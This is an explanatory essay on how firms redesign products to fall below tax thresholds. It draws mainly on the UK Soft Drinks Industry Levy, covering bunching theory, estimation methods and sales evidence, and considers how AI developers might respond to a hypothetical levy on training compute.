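# How firms redesign products to stay below tax thresholds, and what a levy on AI training compute would do

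## What a threshold levy is and what producers can do about it

A threshold levy is a tax or charge that applies only to products at or above a stated value of some measured quantity. Governments have put such thresholds into taxes on cars, flats and soft drinks. Because a product just below the threshold is taxed less or not at all, producers have a reason to redesign their goods to fall below it. Whether the redesign helps anyone depends on what they change. The same question would arise if a government taxed the largest computations used to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The sugar tax is easier to start with, because the tax on a drink can be calculated from its label.

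The British government announced its Soft Drinks Industry Levy in March 2016 and began charging it on 6 April 2018. Companies that packaged or imported soft drinks owed nothing on those with less than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml. *Charging of the soft drinks industry levy* (2017), part of that year's Finance Act, set a rate of 18p a litre for drinks with at least 5 g but less than 8 g, and 24p a litre for drinks with 8 g or more. An ordinary cola contains about 10 g per 100 ml, so the company owed 24p a litre on it, or about 8p on a 330 ml can.

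| Sugar per 100 ml | Levy per litre (April 2018) | Levy saved per litre by removing another 0.1 g per 100 ml |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 g | 0p | nothing |
| 5.0 g | 18p | 18p |
| 7.9 g | 18p | nothing |
| 8.0 g | 24p | 6p |
| 10 g | 24p | nothing |

The rates have since gone up, to 20.8p and 27.8p a litre from April 2026, according to the government's guidance page *Check if your drink is liable for the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*. As the last column shows, the maker of the 10 g drink saves no tax by cutting sugar to 9 g, or even to 8.0 g. At 7.9 g it saves 6p a litre, and at 4.9 g it saves the whole 24p. A competitor whose drink contains 5.2 g can save 18p a litre by taking out just 0.3 g.

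### Notches, kinks and bunching

Economists call a step like this a notch, which is a point where a tiny change in the measured quantity makes the total tax bill jump. The original levy had two, at 5 g and at 8 g. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod, 2013), a survey of notches in tax law, distinguishes them from kinks, where the tax rate on further units changes but the total bill does not jump. Income tax brackets are the familiar example of kinks, since someone who earns one pound over a threshold pays the higher rate only on that pound.

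The drinks levy could have had a kink instead. Suppose the charge had been 4.8p a litre for each gram of sugar per 100 ml above 5 g. The maker of the 10 g drink would still owe 24p a litre, but would save 4.8p a litre with every gram it removed, including the first. The maker of a drink at 5.2 g would owe just under 1p a litre, so it would have little reason to remove the last 0.2 g.

Slemrod also distinguishes notches that depend on the amount of the taxed good from notches that depend on its characteristics. The drinks levy is the second kind, because the company pays by the litre at a rate that depends on sugar content. His example of the first kind is a property tax in Jerusalem. In one zone of the city in 2010, flats of up to 120 square metres were taxed at 40.68 shekels per square metre and larger flats at 54.70 on their entire floor area, so the bill jumped by about 1,682 shekels at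 the threshold. Slemrod repeats an anecdote that some people bought two adjacent flats, each below 120 square metres, and knocked down the wall between them.

If many producers move their products to just below a notch, the products bunch, which means that there are more products just on the favourable side of the threshold than there would be without it. HM Treasury and HMRC's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy consultation* (2025) counted 866 products between 4 g and 4.9 g and described them as clustering under the threshold. A count alone cannot establish bunching, because some drinks would have had that much sugar anyway. Researchers have to measure the excess against the counterfactual distribution, the spread of products if the threshold did not exist, which is difficult to estimate.

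The taxed quantity is what the levy measures, here grams of sugar per 100 ml. The harm is what the government hopes to reduce, here obesity and tooth decay. The two are connected, but the harm depends on how much sugar people consume, not on its concentration in a particular drink. Someone who drinks two 330 ml cans with 4.9 g of sugar per 100 ml gets 32 g of sugar, almost as much as from one can with 10 g per 100 ml, yet the company owes nothing on the two weaker cans. Pure fruit juice is also untaxed, however sweet it is, because it has no added sugar.

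### What the maker of the 10 g drink can do

A producer has six broad options, which companies combine in practice: pay the levy and raise the price, pay it and absorb the cost, reformulate the drink, relabel it, change pack sizes or the product mix, or withdraw the drink.

The first two options leave the drink unchanged. If the company adds the full 24p a litre to the price, some customers will buy less or switch, and sugar consumption may fall as a result. If it absorbs the levy, its profits fall and the price stays the same. Most outcomes fall between these two, with the company passing on part of the levy.

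Reformulation means changing a product's recipe or design to reduce its taxed quantity. The drinks company might replace half the sugar with a sweetener such as sucralose, which does not count as sugar for the levy. A company that goes from 10 g to 4.9 g is doing what the government intended, not exploiting a loophole. HM Treasury and HMRC's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2016), a consultation document published five months after the levy was announced, reminded companies that they had two years to change their recipes before the first bill. It forecast that receipts would fall from £520 million in the first year to £455 million in the third as producers and consumers changed their behaviour.

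Reformulation can also be trivial. The United States once taxed arrow shafts of 18 inches or longer, so manufacturers made them 17.9 inches long (Gillitzer, Kleven and Slemrod, *A characteristics approach to optimal taxation*, 2017). A chart of arrow lengths would have shown a large response to the tax, even though archers would hardly have noticed the difference.

Relabelling means changing how a product is measured or classified without changing the product much. Squash, the British concentrate that people dilute at home, can be relabelled because the levy depends on the sugar content after dilution at the ratio printed on the bottle. Suppose a concentrate contains 30 g of sugar per 100 ml. If the recommended ratio is one part squash to four parts water, the finished drink contains 6 g per 100 ml, and the company owes 90p on each litre of concentrate, which makes five litres of drink. If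 the company prints "one part to six" instead, the drink made at that ratio contains 4.3 g per 100 ml, and the company owes nothing. The concentrate is the same, and people who like strong squash will go on making it strong. HM Treasury and HMRC's 2016 document proposed a power to impose a standard dilution ratio on any company that they believed had chosen its ratio to avoid the levy.

The same document describes several other ways to reclassify a drink or its maker. A company might sell a sugary drink as an ice lolly for freezing at home, or as a powder, both of which the government meant to leave untaxed. It might also split itself into many small companies, brand by brand, so that each qualified for the small-producer exemption. Officials thought this would be uneconomical for the large firms that dominate the market, but they still proposed to treat connected companies as one.

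Some responses fall between reformulation and relabelling. Gillitzer and his co-authors describe an Indonesian vehicle that came about because motorcycles were taxed less than cars. It had three wheels and long benches at the back, and carried up to eight passengers. The vehicle was new, but its main merit was that it counted as a motorcycle. They call this tax-driven product innovation, meaning new combinations of features that were already feasible. Their model leaves out inventions that make previously impossible combinations possible. That simplification is reasonable for motorcycles but may be a poor one for AI training, where techniques change every year.

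Fifth, the company can promote its diet version or move the full-sugar version into smaller cans. The levy is charged by the litre, so smaller cans cut the bill only if people drink less of the full-sugar version. Last, the company can stop selling the drink in Britain. Gillitzer and colleagues call the general phenomenon tax-driven product destruction. It is easy to overlook in the data because withdrawing a sugary drink lowers average sugar content even if no recipe changes.

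### The same question for AI training

A modern AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, which developers find through training. A computer repeatedly makes a prediction from an example, such as the next word in a passage of text, compares it with the right answer, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A training run is one continuous process of fitting a model this way.

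Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the run uses. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article on using this number to decide which models to regulate, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed.

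The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much, though the notation makes the difference easy to miss. A hypothetical machine doing 10¹⁸ operations a second would reach 10²⁵ in about 116 days and 10²⁶ in a little over three years. A developer could stay under a threshold of 10²⁶ with a training run of 9 × 10²⁵ operations, much like the drink at 4.9 g.

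It is less clear what to count as training compute than what to count as sugar. There is no agreed standard, according to the same article. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which the model learns from broad data. They leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Laws differ on which stages count, and where a law leaves one out, a developer can move work into it, which would be similar to the squash label case.

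Two other techniques might replace some of the training compute. One is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. A developer might have the large model answer a million questions and then train the small model to reproduce the answers. Somebody has to train the large model first, so how much tax distillation avoids depends largely on whether that training run was already taxed and whether the large model belongs to the same company.

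Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer, and a levy on training compute would not apply to it. A developer can increase it by having the model reason at length before it replies, or make twenty attempts at a problem and keep the best one. A single answer takes far less computation than a training run, but a popular model gives so many answers that their combined compute can be many times what training used.

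A levy on training runs above a compute threshold could push developers towards many smaller runs, distillation or more computation at the time of use, and it is uncertain whether that would reduce the risks from AI. Slemrod cites an older argument by the economist Yoram Barzel that tax laws can never cover every attribute of a good, so taxing one attribute shifts producers and buyers towards the others. For a drink, the untaxed attributes include sweeteners and bottle size. For an AI model, they include the quality of the training data, the cleverness of the method and the time the model spends on each answer, and any of these can make a model more capable. Training compute is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. If a company splits one run into several, the levy has had a real effect if the resulting model is weaker, but not if the company ends up with the same model, as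 with the flat buyers in Jerusalem.

A levy on training compute is still only a proposal, so there is no record of how AI developers respond to one. The compute thresholds already in law trigger requirements such as reporting and safety evaluations rather than a tax. Meeting those requirements costs money, so the thresholds also create a kind of notch, but no statute sets a charge per operation as the Finance Act set 18p per litre. Evidence on how producers respond to levies therefore has to come from other products.

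That evidence comes in several kinds, which should be kept separate because they establish different things. In the squash example, a researcher who collects labels would record a fall from 6 g to 4.3 g and might report that the levy had worked. A researcher who tests the liquid would find no change in the recipe, and one who follows people's diets or dental records would find no benefit. Product and sales records can show that products moved relative to the threshold, independent tests can show whether the product changed or only the number attached to it, and evidence on consumption or health is needed to show that the harm fell. For AI, there are also experiments on how far other techniques can substitute for training compute, and calculations of what a developer would gain from each response under assumed costs. An experiment can show that a way of avoiding the levy is feasible, and a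 calculation can show that it would be profitable, but neither is an observation of how a company responds to an actual tax.

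## What economic theory predicts at a threshold

A company will redesign a product to get below a tax threshold if the tax it saves is larger than the cost of the redesign. This comparison is more or less the entire model, and it predicts which products companies will redesign, how much they will change them and how large a gap this will leave in the range of products just above the threshold. These predictions depend on redesign costs that usually only the company knows.

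### Which drinks move

The costs in this example are invented, but the tax rates are those of the British drinks levy in 2018. Suppose removing sugar costs a company 3p a litre for each gram per 100 ml. This covers the sweetener and any price cut the company has to make because some customers preferred the old taste. Developing the recipe and relaunching the brand costs another £5 million, however much sugar the company removes and however many litres it sells.

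The company sells 100 million litres of a drink with 10 g of sugar per 100 ml over the period in which it wants to earn back the fixed cost. Removing 5.1 g to reach 4.9 g costs 15.3p a litre, and the fixed cost adds 5p a litre, for a total of 20.3p. Reformulating avoids 24p of tax, so the company does it and is 3.7p a litre better off. A rival sells only 20 million litres of an identical drink over the same period. Its fixed cost is 25p a litre and its total is 40.3p, so it pays the levy instead. It would not reformulate even if its drink had 5.0 g of sugar, because the fixed cost alone is more than any tax it could save.

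The payback period matters as much as the brand's annual sales. If the rival sells 20 million litres a year and is willing to take five years to recover the £5 million, it can also spread that cost over 100 million litres (ignoring interest), so it should reformulate too. Companies that expect a levy to be repealed soon will reformulate less.

Stopping at 7.9 g, just below the upper threshold, is never worthwhile with these costs. It would save the larger company 6p a litre and cost 11.3p. Once the company has paid for a new recipe, taking out another 3 g costs 9p and saves a further 18p, so it does better to go down to 4.9 g.

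A sweeter drink costs more to bring below the line, but the tax saved stays at 24p, so there must be a sugar content at which the company is indifferent. Call the tax saved per litre T, the removal cost per gram c, the fixed cost F, the number of litres V, the drink's original sugar content s and the highest untaxed sugar content L. The company moves the drink if

T > c(s − L) + F/V

and it is indifferent when the two sides are equal, which gives

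s = L + (T − F/V)/c.

For the larger company this is 4.9 + (24 − 5)/3, or about 11.2 g. The levy therefore doesn't change the recipes of the sweetest drinks. Cutting a drink from 12 g to 4.9 g, for example, would cost 26.3p a litre, which is more than the 24p levy, so its maker pays the levy instead.

### The gap above the line

If every drink sold 100 million litres and had the same costs, makers would cut every drink between 5.0 g and 11.2 g to 4.9 g and leave the others unchanged. A chart of sugar content would show a spike just below the threshold and a gap above it.

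Kleven and Waseem derived the same pattern for income taxpayers in *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), and published a later version as *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities* (2013). In Pakistan between 2006 and 2008, crossing into a higher tax bracket raised the rate on a person's whole income, not only the part above the threshold. The marginal taxpayer in their model is the highest earner who would cut their income to the threshold. This person is indifferent between earning that amount and earning the best available income above it, and nobody chooses an income between the two.

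Part of the gap in incomes just above a notch should be empty, however people feel about work. One of the Pakistani notches, at 300,000 rupees, raised the tax rate on all income by 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the rate went from 5% to 7.5%. Someone who earned exactly 300,000 would take home 285,000, and someone above the threshold would have to earn about 308,100 to take home as much. Anyone who earned an amount in between could work less, earn 300,000, and take home more.

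Kleven and Waseem estimated that these ranges still held about 90% of the wage earners, and between 50% and 80% of the self-employed, who would have been there without the notches. Economists usually call whatever holds people back "frictions", which include the trouble of changing jobs and not knowing about the tax rule. People who had filed tax returns before were less likely to end up in these ranges.

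The fixed cost has the same effect in the drinks example. If half of the drinks at each sugar content are small brands selling 20 million litres, the gap is only half empty. The comparison with income is inexact because reformulating a drink always costs something, so no drink above the line is there by obvious mistake. Something is stopping the maker of a drink at 5.0 g from saving 18p a litre, but it could be a sensible reluctance to spend £5 million on a small brand.

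A company may also be unable to hit the threshold precisely. If its batches vary by a few tenths of a gram, it will aim for perhaps 4.5 g to be safe, and the spike at the threshold spreads into a hump below it.

### Kinks and proportional taxes

At a kink the total bill does not jump, so the reason to bunch is weaker. People who would have earned slightly more than the threshold keep less of each pound above it, and some cut back. They stop at the threshold because cutting back further would mean giving up pounds taxed at the old, lower rate. In Saez's model (*Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, 1999), the amount of bunching is proportional to the elasticity of income, which is the percentage change in income when the share people keep of an extra pound changes by 1%. The effect depends on the proportional change in this share, so raising the tax rate from 0% to 10% should have the same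 effect as raising it from 90% to 91%, since both reduce the share by a tenth.

Saez looked for bunching in American tax returns from 1979 to 1994 and found it clearly only at the first kink, where income tax begins. He found none where the rate rose from 15% to 28%, even seven years after the reform that created that step. In the version published in 2010, he also reported bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He could explain this with a simple model of tax evasion, in which people change the income they report but not necessarily the work they do.

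A 2008 reform in Pakistan allows a more direct comparison. It let wage earners choose between a tax schedule with notches and one with kinks, which in effect replaced each notch with kinks at higher incomes. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and Kleven and Waseem found no statistically significant bunching at the new kinks.

A government could instead tax every gram at the same rate, with no threshold. Suppose it charges 2.4p a litre for each gram per 100 ml, so that the tax on the 10 g drink is still 24p. Removing a gram now saves the company 2.4p. If removal costs 3p a gram, the company would lose money on every gram, so it changes nothing, whereas the notch made it cut the sugar by about half. If removal costs 1.5p a gram, the company gains 0.9p on each gram, or 9p on all ten. That is more than the fixed cost of 5p, so it removes all the sugar. Under the notch it stops at 4.9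 g because further cuts save no more tax.

| Removal cost per gram | Litres sold | Sugar under the notched levy | Sugar under 2.4p per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3p | 100 million | 4.9 g | 10 g |
| 3p | 20 million | 10 g | 10 g |
| 1.5p | 100 million | 4.9 g | 0 g |
| 1.5p | 20 million | 10 g | 10 g |

The drop to zero results partly from assuming that every gram costs the same to remove. In practice the last few grams are probably harder to replace than the first, and a company would stop when the next gram cost it more than 2.4p. Even then, a proportional tax gives companies that can remove sugar cheaply a reason to keep cutting below 5 g. A notch can also move companies for which removing sugar is expensive, provided they start close enough to the line. Which of the two removes more sugar in total depends on the mix of companies, so theory alone is not enough to determine it.

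Another advantage of the proportional tax for drinks is that it amounts to 0.24p for every gram of sugar sold, however diluted, since 1 g per 100 ml is 10 g per litre. The total tax would be the same on one strong can as on two weak cans that together contain the same amount of sugar.

### How researchers estimate bunching

Economists have used bunching to study more than income tax. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the method, covers applications to social insurance, regulation and private-sector prices, among others. In all of them, the difficult part is estimating the counterfactual distribution.

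The standard procedure starts by sorting the observations into narrow bins, such as incomes in steps of 100 rupees or drinks in steps of 0.1 g. The researcher then marks off the range around the threshold where the tax has clearly changed the number of observations. The lower end is usually visible on a chart, where the spike begins. The upper end is harder to see. Everyone missing from above the threshold should have moved below it, so Kleven and Waseem set the upper end where the number missing above equals the extra number below. Next, the researcher fits a smooth curve to the bins outside this range and extends it across the range. Kleven and Waseem used a ninth-order polynomial for part of their data, which is flexible enough to follow several bends. The extended curve is the counterfactual, and the excess is the number of observations in the bins below the threshold minus the number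 on the curve.

Researchers can learn about costs from the size of the excess. Suppose that without the levy there would be one drink at every tenth of a gram, each selling 100 million litres. The model predicts that the 63 drinks from 5.0 g to 11.2 g all move to 4.9 g. A researcher who counts 63 extra drinks at 4.9 g, and estimates that each bin would otherwise hold one drink, can infer that the marginal drink came from 63 bins higher, at 11.2 g. This is consistent with a removal cost of 3p and a fixed cost of 5p a litre, but also with a removal cost of 3.8p and no fixed cost. The researcher cannot tell from the count which is correct, even though the two have very different implications for small brands.

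If half of these drinks are small brands that stay where they are, the excess is only about 32, and a researcher who ignored this would conclude that reformulation was much more expensive than it is. Kleven and Waseem correct for this by looking just above the line, where in theory almost no drinks should remain. If half are still there, frictions have halved the response, so doubling the excess gives the original figure of about 63. This works perfectly in the example because the small brands stay wherever they start. It works less well for brands of 50 million litres, which move from 5.2 g but not from 10 g. Looking just above the line then understates frictions, so the corrected figure is too low, and Kleven and Waseem treat it as a lower bound. Their upper bound comes from the point further up where the actual distribution rejoins the curve, which reflects the most responsive people.

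All of this assumes that the distribution would otherwise have been smooth. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) show in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that if the underlying distribution can have any shape, the amount of bunching cannot be used to measure how strongly people respond, because the people in a large bunch might have been there anyway. Few researchers, however, would accept literally any shape. Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) studied a kink in the Norwegian tax system for the self-employed and found that the range of possible answers was often narrow even under weak assumptions.

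The assumption of a smooth distribution fails most obviously at round numbers. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in even thousands, and the notches were also at round numbers, so some of the apparent bunching had nothing to do with tax. Kleven and Waseem estimated that part from the spikes at similar round numbers without a notch, such as 250,000 rupees, and subtracted it. They could not do this at low incomes, where all of the roundest numbers were notches. A food scientist might also prefer a round 5 g of sugar on a label, but that would make the drink taxable under the British levy.

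When only a dozen products are near a threshold, there are too few to fit a meaningful curve, and chance can easily produce a cluster. Seven of ten products on the lower-tax side is weak evidence, because ten coin tosses give seven or more heads about 17% of the time. Sallee and Slemrod (2010), in *Car Notches*, pooled many thresholds in the American tax on inefficient cars and compared the number of models just on either side. Pooling helps because the same share is less likely to arise by chance in a larger sample, and a hundred tosses give seventy or more heads only about once in 25,000 tries.

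The method also fails if the distribution shifts everywhere, because it relies on the assumption that products outside the marked range are where they would have been without the tax. If companies were cutting sugar in all their drinks anyway because tastes were changing, the curve already includes that trend and cannot be used to isolate the levy's effect. If companies withdraw very sweet drinks from sale, the curve is too low at the top and the estimate leaves out the withdrawals. Even in the invented example, the affected range runs up to 11.2 g, well above an ordinary cola, which leaves few ordinary soft drinks above it to fit a curve through. For a levy this large, data from before the announcement would be much safer than a single chart drawn afterwards.

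Bunching estimates also usually assume that people know the true marginal tax rate and react to it, as *Misperceptions of Nonlinear Budget Sets* (Gelber, Jones and colleagues, 2025) points out. Slemrod reports that at least half of the students starting his public finance course believe that the kinks in the American income tax are notches, and that about a quarter still believe it at the end. Large companies with tax departments are presumably less likely to make such mistakes.

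### When a company can change something else

So far the company has had only one way to get below the threshold, but often the rule also depends on another feature of the product. For example, car regulations in many countries let heavier or larger cars use more fuel. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, call the additional feature the secondary attribute, to distinguish it from the characteristic the government is trying to change.

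Suppose, in the drinks model, that the government raises the lower threshold from 5 g to 7 g for drinks with at least 20% fruit juice, and that adding the juice costs 4p a litre, allowing for the sugar in the juice itself. The company with the 10 g drink can still cut its sugar to 4.9 g for 20.3p a litre. It can also add juice and cut the sugar to 6.9 g for 18.3p a litre (4p for the juice, 9.3p for removing 3.1 g and 5p for the fixed cost). It owes no tax either way, so it chooses the less expensive option and adds the juice. The drink ends up with 2 g more sugar per 100 ml than it would without the concession.

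The concession is worth 6p a litre to the company (2 g at 3p each), so it will pay up to 6p a litre to add the juice. In Ito and Sallee's terms, the rule creates an implicit subsidy for juice. The size of the subsidy depends on how much the rule relaxes when the juice content changes and how much each unit of relief is worth to the company. The damage is greatest when juice content is easy to change, and the concession would distort nothing if no company could change it.

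There can be good reasons for such a rule. Ito and Sallee give the example of a large car and a small one facing the same fuel-economy standard. The large car has to improve much more, probably at a higher cost for each extra mile per gallon. It would be cheaper overall for the large car to improve less and the small car more, and a standard that varies with size roughly achieves this. Letting companies trade works better, because the small car's maker can sell its surplus to the large car's maker, which evens out those costs without giving anyone a reason to build bigger cars. Ito and Sallee also mention, without modelling it, that a government might use a second attribute because it gives information about harm that the main measure misses.

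The same comparison applies when the second feature is an unintended loophole in the rule. A squash maker that can print a new dilution ratio for a fraction of a penny a litre will not spend 20p a litre on a new recipe. A bunching estimate based on labels would be the same whichever the firm did.

### The case against notches, and a defence

Sallee and Slemrod object that notches create "large, capriciously varying, local incentives". In the drinks example, the tax saved by getting below 5 g is 60p per gram removed for a drink at 5.2 g, but only 4.7p per gram for one at 10 g. The harm from a gram of sugar surely does not vary like this. Oddly, with sales of 50 million litres and a removal cost of 3p, it is worth cutting a drink from 8.2 g to 4.9 g, but not worth reformulating one at 7.8 g, whose maker pays 18p.

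Suppose each gram of sugar per 100 ml causes 2.4p of harm per litre. The larger company then spends 20.3p a litre reformulating the 10 g drink to prevent about 12.2p of harm, and would spend 5.9p reformulating a 5.2 g drink to prevent 0.7p. A proportional tax at the same 2.4p rate avoids this waste, because the company removes sugar only when doing so costs less than the harm. Economists call a tax set equal to the harm a Pigouvian tax. Sallee and Slemrod concluded that the small changes carmakers made to American cars to cross nearby tax thresholds did more harm than good.

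The best-known defence of notches comes from Blinder and Rosen in *Notches* (1984), published in the *American Economic Review* in 1985. They agree that notches deserve their bad reputation in welfare programmes, where a small rise in earnings can make a family lose its benefits, but they argue that notches can be a cheap way to encourage or discourage a particular activity. Sallee and Slemrod, who call Blinder and Rosen the only economists to have defended notches, explain that the idea is to avoid wasting money on people who would hardly change their behaviour.

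Suppose a government encourages charitable giving by paying 10p for every pound donated, and someone who would have given £1,000 gives £1,050. The government has spent £105 to get an extra £50 for charity. Now suppose it instead offers a flat £60 to anyone who gives at least £1,100, and the same person takes up the offer. The government spends £60 and charity gets an extra £100. Someone who would have given £2,000 anyway also collects £60 without giving any more, but would have collected £200 under the first scheme. These figures are invented, and the flat offer could easily fail, for instance if most donors would have given far less than £1,100. Blinder and Rosen relied on simulations, and the outcome depends on how much donors' tastes differ.

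Similar reasoning applies to the drinks levy. A proportional tax would have to exceed 3.5p per gram to make the company with a removal cost of 3p reformulate its 10 g drink, because the tax saved must also cover the fixed cost. A company that could not change its recipe would then owe more than 35p a litre, compared with 24p under the notch. A government that wants less sugar but cannot get a heavy tax through parliament might reasonably prefer the notch.

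This defence is limited. Blinder and Rosen compare notches only with simple proportional schemes, not with every smooth schedule a government might design. As Slemrod points out, they also do not pose the question as a formal optimal-tax problem, and their model gives no reason to subsidise the favoured good in the first place. If each gram of sugar does only 2.4p of harm, getting the company to remove it at a cost of 3p is still a mistake, however little tax it takes.

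The more common justification is that notches are simple. People may notice and understand a step more easily than a sliding scale, although Slemrod found little evidence either way. Smooth schedules are possible. In the German income tax of 2010, the rate on an extra euro rose continuously from 14% to 24% as income increased from about €8,000 to €13,500.

Slemrod also points out that a proportional tax gives every company a reason to dispute every gram, while under a notch only companies near the threshold have a reason to, and they argue harder because more is at stake. This could matter more for training compute than for sugar, since there is no agreed way to count compute. Every developer who owed a proportional levy would have a stake in the counting rules, whereas a threshold would limit disputes to the developers close to it, who would also have the most to gain from stretching those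 rules.

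## Shop and sales data on the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy

By the time the British drinks levy began in April 2018, companies had changed the recipes of most of the leading brands that would have been subject to it. The Treasury had expected £520 million in the first year and collected £240 million, according to *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (2025), the UK government's reply to a consultation on reforming the levy. The shortfall suggests that companies redesigned their drinks, but a poor forecast could also have caused it. Data on product labels, household purchases and shop sales provide better evidence of redesign.

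### Labels and shopping baskets

Scarborough and colleagues (2020) collected 209,637 observations of soft drinks from supermarket websites, at 85 points in time before and after the government announced the levy in March 2016. They used exempt drinks as a comparison, because a general shift away from sugar should have affected those too. The share of products with more than 5 g of sugar per 100 ml fell from 51.7% before the announcement to 17.9% by February 2019. The UK government infers that 65% of the drinks above the threshold moved below it (33.8 percentage points out of 51.7).

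That inference is a little hasty. The percentage counts every product once, so a cola sold in every shop in the country counts the same as an obscure ginger beer. It would also fall if companies withdrew sugary drinks or launched new diet ones without changing any recipes.

Purchase records can weight each drink by how much of it people buy. *Assessing recent changes to the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* (Brogaard and Vyas, 2026), a report from the Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), an independent research institute in London, uses data from a panel of households who report the food and drink they bring home. It sorts the litres these households bought by sugar content.

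| Sugar per 100 ml | Share of litres, January 2014 to April 2018 | Share of litres, April 2018 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4.5 g | 62% | 74% |
| 4.5 g to 5 g | 2% | 10% |
| 5 g to 8 g | 8% | 5% |
| Over 8 g | 28% | 12% |

The second row shows the bunching. A change in taste might have moved drinks down the whole range, but it is hard to see why it would have put a tenth of all litres into the half-gram band just under the tax line. In 2023, the last full year in the data, the band still held 8%. The "before" column includes two years when companies were already changing recipes, so without the levy the band would probably have held even less than 2%.

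Bunching is nevertheless the smaller part of the shift. Drinks above 5 g lost 19 points of market share, while the band just under the line gained 8 and drinks with less than 4.5 g gained 12 (the figures are rounded). Some of those 12 points must come from recipes that companies cut well below the line, but others come from people buying diet drinks, which were already becoming more popular before anyone had proposed a levy. Attributing the whole shift to the levy would therefore overstate its effect.

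The households that ate and drank the most sugar changed their purchases the most. Among the quarter that got the largest share of their calories from free sugars (added sugar, plus the sugar in honey, syrups and juice), drinks with over 8 g of sugar per 100 ml fell from 39% to 18% of the litres they bought, and drinks just under the tax threshold rose from 2% to 12%. Their sugar from soft drinks fell from 16.3 g to 11.0 g per person per day, compared with a fall from 10.5 g to 7.5 g across all households.

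### What the till data add

To separate the levy's effect from the trend, researchers need to know when each recipe changed. *Does a Spoonful of Sugar Levy Help the Calories Go Down?* (Dickson, Gehrsitz and Kemp, 2023) uses those dates and weekly till records from around 45,000 shops between July 2014 and January 2020. Both came from AG Barr, a Scottish soft drinks company where Kemp works. The company had bought the till data for its own use and had checked labels in shops every week. As a drinks company, it has an interest in the finding that most of the benefit came from new recipes. It allowed the researchers to publish only aggregated results, so outsiders cannot check them brand by brand.

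Dickson and his co-authors studied the 100 leading brands, which made up about 73% of spending in the data. Thirty-four of these changed their recipes after the announcement, at different times over two years, depending on how hard the drink was to reformulate and what the company already had in development. Because the timing varied, the researchers could compare each brand's calories sold before and after its change with those of brands that had yet to change their recipes. This comparison removes the effect of anything that moved the whole market, such as hot weather or a health campaign.

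Two months after a brand reformulated, the calories people bought from it were just over 50% lower than they would otherwise have been, and they stayed at that level. Much of this drop follows directly from the new recipe, since a drink with half the sugar has about half the calories. The more important finding is that people kept buying the drinks. None of the changes in sales volume were statistically significant, and prices did not change. Companies mostly did not publicise the new recipes. Shoppers could not spot the change from the coloured nutrition label either, because a 330 ml can with about 5 g of sugar per 100 ml was still marked red for sugar.

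Because the result is an average over 34 brands, it could include one that lost a quarter of its customers alongside others that gained a little, and under the confidentiality rule nobody outside the companies would know. The result therefore supports the claim that brands usually lost few sales when they reformulated, but some may have lost many.

Dickson and colleagues then added up the levy's effects as of the end of their data. New recipes removed 5.1 billion calories a week. Higher prices on the drinks that still owed the levy removed another 1.2 billion by cutting cola sales by 2.8 million litres. (The paper gives the litres as a daily figure, but at 420 calories a litre it has to be weekly.) People who switched to other sugary but exempt drinks added back 0.2 billion. The net reduction was 6.1 billion calories a week, 84% of it from reformulation. Over the same years, total calories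 from the main brands fell from about 23 billion a week to 15 billion, so on this estimate the levy caused three quarters of the fall and the older trend towards diet drinks caused the rest.

Their headline figure is larger, at 8.5 billion calories a week, or about 18 a day for each person in Britain. The researchers got the extra 2.4 billion by extrapolating from their main results to supermarkets' own brands, discount chains, pubs and restaurants. They call it "all but certain" that supermarkets cut their own brands to just under 5 g. This is plausible, and own brands account for only about 0.2 billion of the total. But the extrapolations together make up more than a quarter of it.

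The comparison between early and late brands measures how a new recipe changed calories, but it can't establish whether the company would have kept the old recipe without the levy. Fanta and Dr Pepper had already replaced some of their sugar in 2013 and 2014, before there was a levy to avoid, so a few of the later changes would presumably have happened anyway. But it is unlikely that dozens of brands independently chose the same two years and a sugar content just under 5 g.

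A fall in the calories sold in soft drinks does not prove that harm fell, because people could have made up the sugar with chocolate. Dickson and colleagues did not study this, but they cite American research that found no such switch after drinks taxes. The UK government cites studies that found a relative reduction of 12% in children's hospital admissions for the removal of decayed teeth. The reduction was 28.6% for children under five and 5.5% for those aged five to nine. These admissions measure health directly, and a company cannot reduce them just by changing the figures on a label. But the levy applied to the entire country at once, which left no unaffected group of British children for comparison, so the estimates depend on a guess about how admissions would have changed without it.

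### The four brands that kept their sugar

Among the major brands, only full-sugar Coca-Cola, Pepsi, Red Bull and Monster Energy stayed above the threshold and paid the higher rate. This is odd under the simple model of redesign costs, because the fixed cost of a new recipe must be close to nothing per litre for a brand as large as Coca-Cola. A cola with 10 g of sugar per 100 ml saves 24p a litre by removing 5.1 g. If its maker still prefers to pay, it must expect either that each gram removed would cost it more than about 4.7p a litre, nearly all of it in lost sales to customers who dislike the new taste, or that it can pass the levy on to its customers.

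Both are likely. The cola and energy drink markets were each close to a duopoly, so anyone who disliked a reformulated Coca-Cola could easily switch to the unchanged Pepsi. All four brands already had sugar-free versions, so customers who minded the price could switch to one without leaving the company. Dickson and colleagues suggest that energy drink buyers are less sensitive to price and think of sugar as part of what makes the drink work.

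The price data support the second explanation. Including value-added tax, the higher rate of the levy was about 29p a litre. The researchers fitted one price trend to the weeks before the levy and another to the weeks after it, then measured the jump between them. Full-sugar cola went up by 36p a litre in large bottles and multipacks, and by 41p in small containers meant for drinking on the go. Some of the increase came from smaller packs. For example, some shops replaced the 1.75-litre bottle of Coke with a 1.5-litre one. Diet versions also went up, typically by 6p to 8p, though the levy didn't apply to them.

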